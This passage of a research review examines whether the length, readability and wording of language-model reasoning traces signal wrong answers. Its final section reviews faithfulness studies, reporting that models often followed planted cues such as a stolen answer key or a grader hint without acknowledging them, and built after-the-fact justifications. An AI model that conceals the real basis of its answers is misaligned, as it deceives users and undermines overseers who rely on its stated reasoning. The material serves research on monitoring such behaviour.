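Agreement among several attempts at the same question predicts errors better than length does, but it takes more compute. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, agreement among eight attempts had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500, compared with 0.868 for length. Althoubi also tested whether length and other signals could improve a majority vote by weighting the attempts. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model did significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so even a signal with a high AUROC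 could correct very few answers.

Length may be more useful as mild reassurance. In the example with 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the first cut-off leaves 660 answers unflagged, and 30 of those are wrong. Accepting only the unflagged answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.5%, but the other 340 have to be checked or discarded.

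## Experiments that lengthen, shorten or add reasoning

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning traces, but that doesn't show which causes which. A model that keeps writing may abandon a right answer, or it may make a mistake early on and then write more because its steps don't fit together. To separate these explanations, researchers have to lengthen or shorten the reasoning and see whether accuracy changes, or cause an error and see whether the text gets longer.

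### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer. Whenever a model was about to write the tag that ends its reasoning, they replaced the tag with "Wait" and let the model continue. They did this repeatedly on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, using three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

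Without extended reasoning, the smallest model got 82.2% of the GSM8K problems right, with traces averaging 385 tokens. As its reasoning was extended, accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The other models and problem sets showed the same rise and fall. The questions were the same throughout, so harder questions can't explain the fall.

The researchers also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured how varied they were. On GSM8K, the entropy of the answers rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens, which is the entropy of about 16 equally likely answers. Ghosal and colleagues think this growing variety explains both the rise and the fall in accuracy. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance v, centred at a distance d from the right answer, and the reward for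 an answer follows a bell curve with variance r around the right answer:

expected reward = 1/√(2π(r + v)) × exp(−d² / (2(r + v)))

If d is 3 and r is 1, the expected reward rises from 0.010 to 0.081 as the spread v increases from 0.25 to 8, then falls to 0.038 when v reaches 99. Answers clustered tightly around a wrong value almost never land near the right one. Spreading them out makes some land near it more often, but if they are spread very widely, most miss. The researchers therefore call the early gain in accuracy an illusion, because the centre of the answers hasn't moved.

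Their simplified model keeps the centre fixed, so that conclusion needs separate evidence, and Nohara and colleagues found some evidence against it. They trained models to write at different lengths, and individual answers were most accurate at an intermediate length. But the most common answer kept getting more accurate as traces got longer, even where individual answers got no better or got worse. Variety alone shouldn't improve the most common answer, so longer reasoning probably helped those models somewhat too.

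The decline also appears in a larger model. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. At the largest budget, 2.84 right answers turned wrong for every wrong answer that turned right. The drop from the peak is only about five of the set's 198 questions, though, and extra reasoning did more good than harm up to that peak.

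These experiments show that extra reasoning can cause errors, but not how many ordinary long wrong answers arise that way. In the GSM8K test, the researchers added "Wait" after the model had already finished, which hints that something is wrong, and the longest traces were about 40 times their natural length. A model that writes 16,000 tokens unprompted, however, may not have found an answer yet.

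### Choosing the shortest trace

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, left the traces alone and chose among them. They had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the accuracy of the shortest attempt, a random attempt and the longest. These are the averages on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each:

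| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The researchers excluded attempts that hit the length limit, so cut-offs can't explain these gaps, though they might partly explain the gaps of more than 5,000 tokens that Yi and colleagues found. The table also shows that, compared with picking an attempt at random, picking the longest lowers accuracy more than picking the shortest raises it. On GPQA-Diamond, the longest attempt was 5 to 13 points worse than a random one, while the shortest was between 0.4 points worse and 4 points better. An unusually long trace is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than an unusually short one is that it is right.

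On some hard questions, wrong answers are no longer than right ones. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. In the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, R1-32B's right answers averaged 8,300 tokens and its wrong ones 7,800. Right answers were also slightly longer in two other models, and equally long in the fourth. Lucky guesses may explain this, since the questions are multiple choice. On the hardest third of the mathematics problems, where guessing seldom works, wrong answers were still longer in all four models.

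The researchers also counted words that suggest a change of course, such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". R1-32B used an average of 95 in its right mathematics traces and 352 in its wrong ones. Right traces usually contained fewer of these words even among traces of similar length, although R1-670B was an exception on mathematics. This appears to conflict with Althoubi's finding that hedging words add no information once length is known, but the two studies used different word lists, and neither compares right and wrong answers to the same question.

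Choosing the shortest attempt doesn't show that shortening an attempt would make it more accurate. An attempt may be short because the model found a good method straight away, and cutting a longer attempt to the same length wouldn't supply that method.

Training on shorter traces comes closer to testing whether length affects accuracy. Hassid and colleagues collected ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest solution to each problem, another on a random one and a third on the longest. The copy trained on the shortest solutions got 57.9% right on the mathematics competitions, compared with 56.3% for random and 56.0% for longest. Its traces were about 6% shorter than those of the copy trained on random solutions, so the experiment barely changed length. The shortest training solutions were probably also correct more often,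 which alone could explain the gain.

Other training experiments suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. In *Breaking the Illusion of Reasoning in Polish LLMs* (2026), training on low-quality reasoning didn't bring the same gains as training on good reasoning of similar length. Yi and colleagues trained models to write much shorter traces, and accuracy stayed about the same. If length caused most of the errors, accuracy should have gone up. Length therefore looks more like a symptom of errors than a cause, although training can change much else about a model at the same time.

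There is probably no single best length for a model's reasoning. *When More Is Less* found that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Nohara and colleagues found that penalising length can harm a model that is still learning to reason, while suitable length control helps one that already can.

### Padding a trace with numbers

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of length when the extra text is useless. The researchers first measured ordinary reasoning traces from three open models, using 1,000 questions from each of four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The median trace with a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace with a right one, depending on the question set. The researchers excluded unfinished answers but pooled the three models, so differences between models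 may account for some of the gap. The lengths of right and wrong traces also overlapped a lot, and length separated the two with an average AUROC of only 0.686.

They then had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, with an empty reasoning trace. Next they filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) and put the same answer after it. At each length they checked that this was still the model's most likely answer, so any change in an uncertainty score came from the padding.

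The padding raised scores that add up the model's uncertainty over all tokens and lowered scores that average it per token. In an invented example, an answer has five tokens, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, so the sum is 2 and the average is 0.4. Adding 1,000 counting tokens with an uncertainty of 0.01 each leaves the answer unchanged but raises the sum to 12 and lowers the average to about 0.012. The same answer now looks six times as uncertain by the sum and more than 30 times as certain by the average.

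A finding that longer traces are "more uncertain" may therefore partly reflect how uncertainty is calculated. Scores based on a single point in the text were much steadier. These included the probability of the first token and the researchers' own measure of doubt, taken from the model's internal state at the end of the trace.

Averaged scores are still informative in ordinary traces. When Braun and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of average entropy fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, which was inevitable because the comparison removed most of the variation in length.

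The padding test also helps interpret the "Wait" experiment. Thousands of tokens of counting left the answers unchanged, while repeated prompts to reconsider led models to abandon right answers. The errors may therefore come from reconsidering rather than from length alone. This comparison is only suggestive, because questions about the colour of snow are far easier than competition problems, and models don't normally count to 20,000 before answering.

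### Causing errors with a misleading detail

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, took the opposite approach, causing errors and then checking what happened to the text. The experiment used 38 models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in four versions. Two versions contained an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. A question about how much a company should produce might mention what it paid for its headquarters years ago. One version with the passage and one without it ended with "Provide a complete explanation." Every model answered each version five times, so the comparisons hold both the model and the problem fixed.

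| | No misleading detail | Misleading detail |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% right | 43.6% right |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% right | 49.1% right |

The misleading detail lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Requesting an explanation made responses about 18% longer and raised accuracy by about 6 points, but it didn't measurably reduce the accuracy lost to the misleading detail.

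Another model graded the explanations. When the problem contained the misleading detail, the share with correct reasoning fell from 0.579 to 0.459, but the share that were coherent, meaning the final answer followed from the reasoning shown, fell only from 0.859 to 0.846. Even if every incoherent response was wrong, about 70% of the wrong answers to the misleading versions must have followed from their reasoning. A reader who checks only for coherence would miss most of these errors.

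Length wouldn't have helped much either. The misleading detail reduced the number of tokens by an estimated 3%, with a margin of error from about a 10% decrease to a 6% increase. This average includes the many responses whose correctness didn't change. If a 6% increase came entirely from the roughly 12% of responses that the detail made wrong, those responses would be about 50% longer. The experiment therefore rules out a doubling in the length of those responses, but not a moderate increase.

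Across models, those that wrote more tokens on average were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Long answers are therefore not a reason to avoid a model, even if an unusually long answer from that model is a warning that it may be wrong.

The evidence for the title's claim about confidence is weak. In separate calls, Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and the misleading detail lowered the rating by 0.18 points on average (p = 0.071). This hints that the models didn't notice the detail was misleading, but the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance, and Akimitsu didn't ask the models how sure they were of their answers.

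The detail lowered accuracy most on problems that models rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest compared with 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had never solved many of the hardest problems, so they couldn't do worse on them.

This experiment shows that a model can make an error without writing noticeably more or becoming incoherent. The result may not apply to errors with other causes. A misleading detail gives the model a clear but wrong approach to follow, whereas a model that can't find any approach may well ramble.

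### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Adding reasoning can also make errors harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. They tested eight methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Some methods use token probabilities or the model's internal state, some ask the model how certain it is, and others check whether repeated answers agree.

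In a first test on multiple-choice questions covering a broad set of academic subjects, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 80.8% to 91.6%. But the model's answer probabilities became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones, with their AUROC falling from 0.800 to 0.761. Once a model has written several steps in favour of an answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not the steps are right.

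The wording of a model's reasoning can also raise its stated certainty in a wrong answer. When a model reasoning in steps was asked for Walter Matthau's first film, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and answered incorrectly, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

In the main experiment, detection became worse in 440 of the 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt, grading method and detection method. That is 57%, not far above the 50% one would expect if reasoning made no difference. For the seven detection methods with detailed counts, the figure was 66% when a program graded answers by their wording, but only 53% when it graded them by meaning. The 53% figure is probably more reliable, because grading by wording can penalise a right answer for being long.

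Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between repeated answers held up better than the rest. The counts support this only loosely. The two agreement-based methods got worse in 48 and 56 of 96 cases, compared with 64 to 68 for three of the others, but one method based on the model's internal state got worse in only 41.

Detection could have weakened even if the reasoning hid nothing. In the test with Llama, step-by-step reasoning more than halved the number of errors. If it corrected the ones that were easiest to detect, those left would be harder to spot. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare detection on the same wrong answers with and without the steps. The paper gives one such comparison, in which a model says both times that Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, and the detection method rates the answer as less suspicious when it comes with steps.

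In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, length predicted errors about equally well in the models that reasoned and in those that didn't, so not every cue weakens when a model reasons. This is compatible with other cues weakening, because writing out an argument can raise the probability the model assigns to a wrong answer without making the argument any shorter.

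## Readability and wording of right and wrong explanations

Two explanations of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow, so convolutedness has to be measured separately from length. To test whether wrong explanations are more convoluted, a researcher could collect right and wrong explanations of the same questions and compare their Fog index or Flesch reading ease at equal length. No large study appears to have done this, either with these formulas or with measures of sentence structure.

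Several studies have scored the readability of models' explanations without comparing right ones with wrong ones. *ELI-Why* compared explanations written for different audiences and found that GPT-4 used longer sentences and harder words for more educated readers, as it had been asked to. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the Flesch readability scores of explanations for questions in African American English and in Standard American English, and measured accuracy separately.

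In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the readability of questions that models answered correctly and incorrectly, but not the readability of the models' explanations. They gave three OpenAI models 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for the CFA, a qualification for investment analysts. The median Flesch readability score was about the same for the questions a model got right and the ones it got wrong. This makes it less likely that convoluted questions confound the comparison by causing both errors and convoluted explanations. The models also had to explain each choice in up to 100 words. Yao and colleagues used these explanations to classify the errors, and could have scored their readability with little extra work.

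*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the readability of several kinds of explanation for answers to questions about images. A model wrote each explanation in 80 to 100 words, so length hardly varied. On the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which converts sentence length and syllable counts into a US school grade, plain justifications averaged 9.9 and step-by-step reasoning averaged 10.1. Versions that the model had rewritten to persuade the reader averaged about 11.1. The difference between the lowest and highest averages is equivalent to adding about three words per sentence.

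The only text with an unusually high reading level was a fixed template, at grade 16.7. It used the phrases "spatial arrangement" and "salient features" without mentioning anything in the particular image. A high score here was a sign of empty writing, while explanations in favor of a specific answer were fairly easy to read. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong, but Cai and colleagues don't give separate reading levels for right and wrong answers.

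### Longer legal answers, higher scores

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* comes closest to the missing comparison because it measured length, readability and correctness on the same texts. Fifteen models wrote 11,055 free-text answers to 737 questions. Longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.21, whereas longer traces went with errors in most of the mathematics studies. The correlation between the models' average lengths and average scores was 0.78. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 150 words and a correctness score of 0.428, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 72 words and 0.340.

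The scoring may favour longer answers. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and compares them with an expert's reference answer. Three-quarters of the score is an F1 based on matching claims rather than matching words, and the rest measures similarity of meaning. Suppose the reference makes six claims. An answer with two claims, both correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. An answer with six claims, of which four match and two are wrong, has a precision and recall of 2/3, so its F1 is higher, at 0.67, despite the errors.

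The same formula lowers the score of a long answer when the reference is short, as in the earlier "Paris" example. Extra words therefore raise the score only when the expert's reference is also long. The benchmark has both kinds of question. Answers to the 55 open-ended questions averaged 308 words and a score of 0.475, while answers to the 682 narrower ones averaged 91 words and 0.364. The researchers think length partly explains this gap in scores.

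I would be a mistake to put the whole link down to scoring, though.

Legal experts confirmed the models' ranking when they graded a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them, so the models that write more seem to know more law. The 0.21 figure combines different models, questions and formats, so it can't show whether the longer of two answers by the same model to the same question is more likely to be right.

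Denser prose also seemed to go with better answers at first. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation between reading ease and correctness across the 15 models was −0.31 (p = 0.27), and they conclude that density is only weakly related to quality. With 15 averages, only a correlation stronger than about 0.53 would be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. The test also compares models, not individual answers. If anything, the estimate suggests that models with harder-to-read answers tend to be correct more often, contrary to the suspicion that wrong answers are harder to read.

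Another problem with treating dense prose as a warning is that it may just be a model's usual style, even on simple questions. On those questions, the experts' reference answers averaged 52.5 for reading ease and the models' answers averaged 42.8. On complex questions, the averages were almost identical (37.7 and 37.4). The models simplified their writing much less than the experts did when the subject allowed it.

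### Wording at equal length

Other researchers have compared the wording of right and wrong reasoning traces while holding length constant. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* did this with six reasoning models and two tasks. In H-ARC, the model has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Cortes consists of two-way judgments about how things relate to each other. For each feature of the wording, the study estimated a regression of this form:

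feature = b × correct + c × log(word count) + model baseline + puzzle baseline

The baselines mean that a model that always hedges, or a puzzle that makes every model hedge, can't produce the result alone. The table shows how wrong traces differed from right ones of the same length:

| Feature of the trace | H-ARC | Cortes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words per 1,000 characters | 0.43 more (p = 0.0007) | 0.82 more (p = 0.33) |
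| Repeated five-word sequences | 1.6 points fewer (p = 0.09) | 7.4 points more (p < 0.001) |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.4 points more (p = 0.006) | 4.1 points fewer (p = 0.001) |

On H-ARC, a wrong trace of 10,000 characters would contain about four more hedging words than a right one of the same length. On Cortes, wrong traces repeated themselves more and used a narrower vocabulary. The reverse was true on H-ARC, but the difference in repetition could be chance and the difference in vocabulary is tiny. Phrases that retract a step, such as "scratch that", were about equally common in right and wrong traces on both tasks.

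The Cortes figures are based on only five to eight errors per model, fewer than 50 in all. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the study compares different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. Even so, a rule such as "distrust repetitive traces" would have helped on one task but not the other.

The hedging result on H-ARC seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding that hedge counts are mostly a proxy for length. The two studies used different tasks (coloured grids and competition mathematics) and different word lists. The choice of word list matters a good deal because the same word can be used in different ways.

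### Doubt, correction and checking

*Humans Disengage* counts "wait" as a hedging word. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) instead give it as a typical sign of self-correction, which they distinguish from expressing doubt. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 open models for nine behaviours. For each behaviour, they then subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from the accuracy of traces with it.

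To control for difficulty, they also sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a reasoning version and an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, and compared traces for the same problem. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | All text-only models, questions pooled | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
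| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Corrects itself | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Confidence fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

In the pooled data, traces that expressed doubt were right much less often. For the reasoning version, this difference disappeared when comparing traces for the same question, as expected if hard questions cause both the doubt and the errors. For the ordinary version, most of the difference remained, which fits the uncertainty explanation better. Self-correction was associated with right answers in every column, so a word list that counts "wait" and "maybe" together may combine a sign of right answers with a sign of wrong ones.

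The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces. A judge with that information will readily label the model's confidence in a wrong answer as misplaced. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was rare among lucky guesses, so it doesn't just repeat whether the answer was right. But the same judge also decided which answers were lucky guesses. Users don't have the correct answer, so they couldn't apply the label in the same way. The problem is probably smaller for doubt and self-correction, which are more visible in the text, though a judge might still be quicker to label a revision as a correction when it leads to the right answer.

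Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, weigh doubt against checking with no judge at all. They count words and phrases that express doubt, such as "not sure", and ones that signal a check, such as "let me verify", and compute:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedging phrases / (checking phrases + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedging phrases divided by one more than the number of checking phrases. A trace with six hedging phrases has a ratio of 2 if it has two checking phrases and 0.5 if it has eleven. The ratio depends much less on length than a plain count does. If a trace with four hedges and three checks doubles in length and both counts double, the hedge count rises from 4 to 8, but the ratio rises only from 1 to 1.14.

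For the four models whose full traces were available, the average AUROCs were:

| Question set | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Trace length |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 0.731 | 0.591 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.763 | 0.760 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.809 | 0.670 |

The ratio clearly beat length on two sets and tied on the third. However, all three sets are multiple choice, the format where Althoubi found length weakest, and nobody has tested the ratio on open-ended answers. Adding the model's stated confidence to the ratio gave an average AUROC of 0.790 over all seven models, compared with 0.775 for length plus stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

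Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 had no hedging phrases, and 96.1% of those led to right answers, compared with about 80% of all traces. By subtraction, traces with at least one hedging phrase were still right about three-quarters of the time. A lack of hedging is therefore a fairly good sign that the answer is right, but hedging is only weak evidence that it's wrong. Pandey and colleagues didn't compare answers to the same question, so much of the difference could come from easy questions leading to both less hedging and more right answers.

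They also re-examined the 54 unhedged traces marked wrong and blamed the grading, the answer key or an ambiguous question for 46 of them, which would raise the accuracy of unhedged traces from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they didn't re-examine the hedged traces marked wrong, some of which were presumably right too, so the 99.4% isn't comparable with the uncorrected accuracy of the other traces.

Hedging also varies by model. About 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces had no hedging phrases, compared with fewer than 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Anthropic and Google show only summaries of the reasoning, so the summarizing may have removed or added some of the hedging.

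A prompt can change the wording too. Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and the share of MATH-500 traces that did so rose from 55% to 98%. A rule that flagged doubt would then have flagged almost every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%, and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of mathematics questions. The instruction changed several things about the traces at once, so the lost accuracy can't be attributed to the doubting words alone.

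### Garbled traces from a faulty host

Some traces are hard to read in a more basic sense, because they break down into gibberish. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported this for DeepSeek-R1. Its author put 100 GPQA-Diamond questions to the model three times each, without the answer options, and had GPT-4o rate how illegible each trace was. R1's weights are public, so many companies run their own copies, and the traces came from one such host. Another researcher later ran the same code on a different host's copy:

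| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces rated 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

About 70% of the original host's most garbled traces ended in wrong answers. The host had probably set the model up badly, which both garbled the text and caused many of the errors, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that unreadable reasoning is a sign of error. The re-run allows a comparison on the questions where the original host's traces were most garbled. The original host's copy of the model got 78% of them wrong, while the new host's copy reasoned legibly and got 48% wrong. Those questions were harder than average, since the new host's copy got only 28.8% wrong overall, but difficulty can't explain a 30-point gap on the same questions.

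No official copy was available to confirm this, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service. The paper's author found the re-run fairly convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. The author also said GPT-4o had rated some legible traces as very hard to follow. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the paper had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others.

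A faulty deployment is a confounder unrelated to difficulty, uncertainty or concealment. Garbled text is still a good reason for users to distrust an answer, and it gives researchers a reason to check that a model performs as well as it should before drawing conclusions from how it writes.

### A proposal for a direct test

The design below is a proposal, not a completed study. A researcher would choose 200 questions with short, checkable answers that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and ask each one 20 times. The prompt would request an explanation of 80 to 100 words in plain prose, since equations and bullet points distort the Fog index. A program would mark only the final answer, so that the length of the explanation couldn't affect the grade. The researcher would then estimate:

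Fog = question baseline + β × wrong + γ × log(word count) + residual

Here "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each question has its own baseline, so β is the difference in Fog between wrong and right explanations of the same question at equal length. Difficulty is the same for every attempt at a question, which means it can't go into this regression alongside the baselines. It needs a second one:

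question baseline = a + δ × difficulty + residual

The share of other models that fail a question would measure its difficulty. If the Fog index of explanations of the same question has a standard deviation of 2 points, 250 wrong explanations and 250 right ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. The 4,000 explanations in this design should easily include that many of each.

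A positive δ with a β close to zero would suggest that harder questions, rather than wrong answers, lead to higher Fog scores. A reader with two explanations of the same question then couldn't use Fog to tell which was wrong.

If β is clearly positive, uncertainty is the most likely cause. The researcher can check this by adding a measure of how unsure the model was on each attempt, such as the entropy of its tokens. If uncertainty is the cause, β should then shrink towards zero, and right explanations should also be hard to read when the model was unsure. The reasoning trace should show the same pattern as the explanation.

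Even if β stayed positive after that check, the researcher could establish concealment only by also giving the model something to hide on a random half of the attempts and adding a term for this to the regression. If concealment makes explanations harder to read, having something to hide should raise the Fog index of the explanation more than that of the trace, including on questions where the model always gives the same answer.

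Like the benchmark for managers' Fog, this design would miss any obscurity that right and wrong explanations share.

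## Whether models' explanations conceal, and whether the text shows it

### What concealment requires

Suppose a quiz question about cookware includes a stray note that lists C, copper, as the right answer. A model picks C because of the note, then writes, "I chose C because copper conducts heat well." Copper does conduct heat well, but the explanation leaves out the note, which was the actual reason for the choice.

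For this to be strategic concealment, the model would need to have information that the note decided its answer and not give it to the reader. Something, most likely its training, would have to reward it for leaving the note out. It would also have to be able to word its text to hide the note's role. A manager who obscures a loss meets all three conditions, since the manager has seen the accounts, stands to gain from a higher share price and chooses the wording.

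Models can mislead readers without concealing anything. A model that picks aluminium because it has the conductivity figures wrong has made an honest mistake, and its explanation may faithfully describe how it went wrong. A model may also settle on an answer almost at once and then write plausible reasons that didn't produce it. That explanation is unfaithful, but the model need not have had an incentive to hide how it reached the answer, and it may not have usable information about what influenced it.

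Models often seem to justify an answer after settling on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two times often differed, usually because the model kept reasoning after it had settled. This makes the trace longer without being an attempt to conceal anything. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues found that Qwen3 could often answer correctly after the first of about 62 steps.

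### Planted cues and damaged traces

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for testing faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to the reasoning traces of Claude models, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half of its reasoning missing, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. How much the trace mattered varied a lot by task, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026).

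The models in those studies are long out of date, but researchers still use both methods. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a trace tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. Neither method directly tests for concealment. A model may not need its trace because the question is easy, and it may omit a cue because it has no record of the cue's influence.

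Young planted cues pointing to wrong options in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 open reasoning models. A cue counted as influencing a model only if adding it made the model switch to the wrong option it pointed to, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the cue. Overall, 69.7% of the traces did, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

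Young also tried a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and referred only the unclear cases to three other models:

| Cue | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
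| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most for the expert. The second method counts any matching phrase as an acknowledgement, even when a model mentions the professor and then presents the answer as its own conclusion. A figure such as "54% faithful" therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

Under both methods, the models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than they acknowledged most of the other cues. This counts against concealment, because a model that was hiding things would have most reason to hide its use of the key. However, the cue included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have prompted the model to mention the source.

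Young found no consistent link between the length of a model's traces and its faithfulness. The median trace of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had 951 tokens, and by Claude's judgment the model acknowledged the cue 84.9% of the time. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged the cue 56.9% of the time. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show whether a given model writes more when it doesn't acknowledge the cue.

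### Contradictory answers to opposite questions

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Each model answered every question ten times.

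One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the researchers' example, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly said no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument seems reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to see both to notice the inconsistency.

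In other pairs, the model changed the facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently said one novel had about 700 pages. It usually said the other had over 800 pages when asked whether that novel was longer, and about 600 when asked whether it was shorter, which led it to answer "yes" to both questions.

A model that simply doesn't know the facts can also contradict itself, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met strict conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the question it did worse on had to be the one where this leaning gave the wrong answer. These are the rates for models released in 2024 and 2025:

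| Model | Released | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2024 | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 2024 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, brief extended thinking | 2025 | 0.04% |

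Reasoning models did best, but we can't assume these rates apply to the models of late 2026. For the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful when the researchers collected more answers, so some of these cases were probably due to chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models leaned towards an answer first and then built an argument for it. Their evidence is that they could partly predict the leaning from the models' internal state before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls. That can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs the model used the same facts and changed only the argument. But a model would gain nothing by hiding a general leaning towards "yes", so this is better evidence of justification after the fact than of concealment.

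### Whether unfaithful answers were longer

According to an appendix to the same study, length doesn't predict unfaithfulness. Responses averaged 1,610 characters for unfaithful pairs and 1,496 for the rest, and the correlation across all models was 0.009. But these figures pool models that differ in how much they write and how often they are unfaithful. Calculated separately for each model, the correlation was positive for 12 of the 16.

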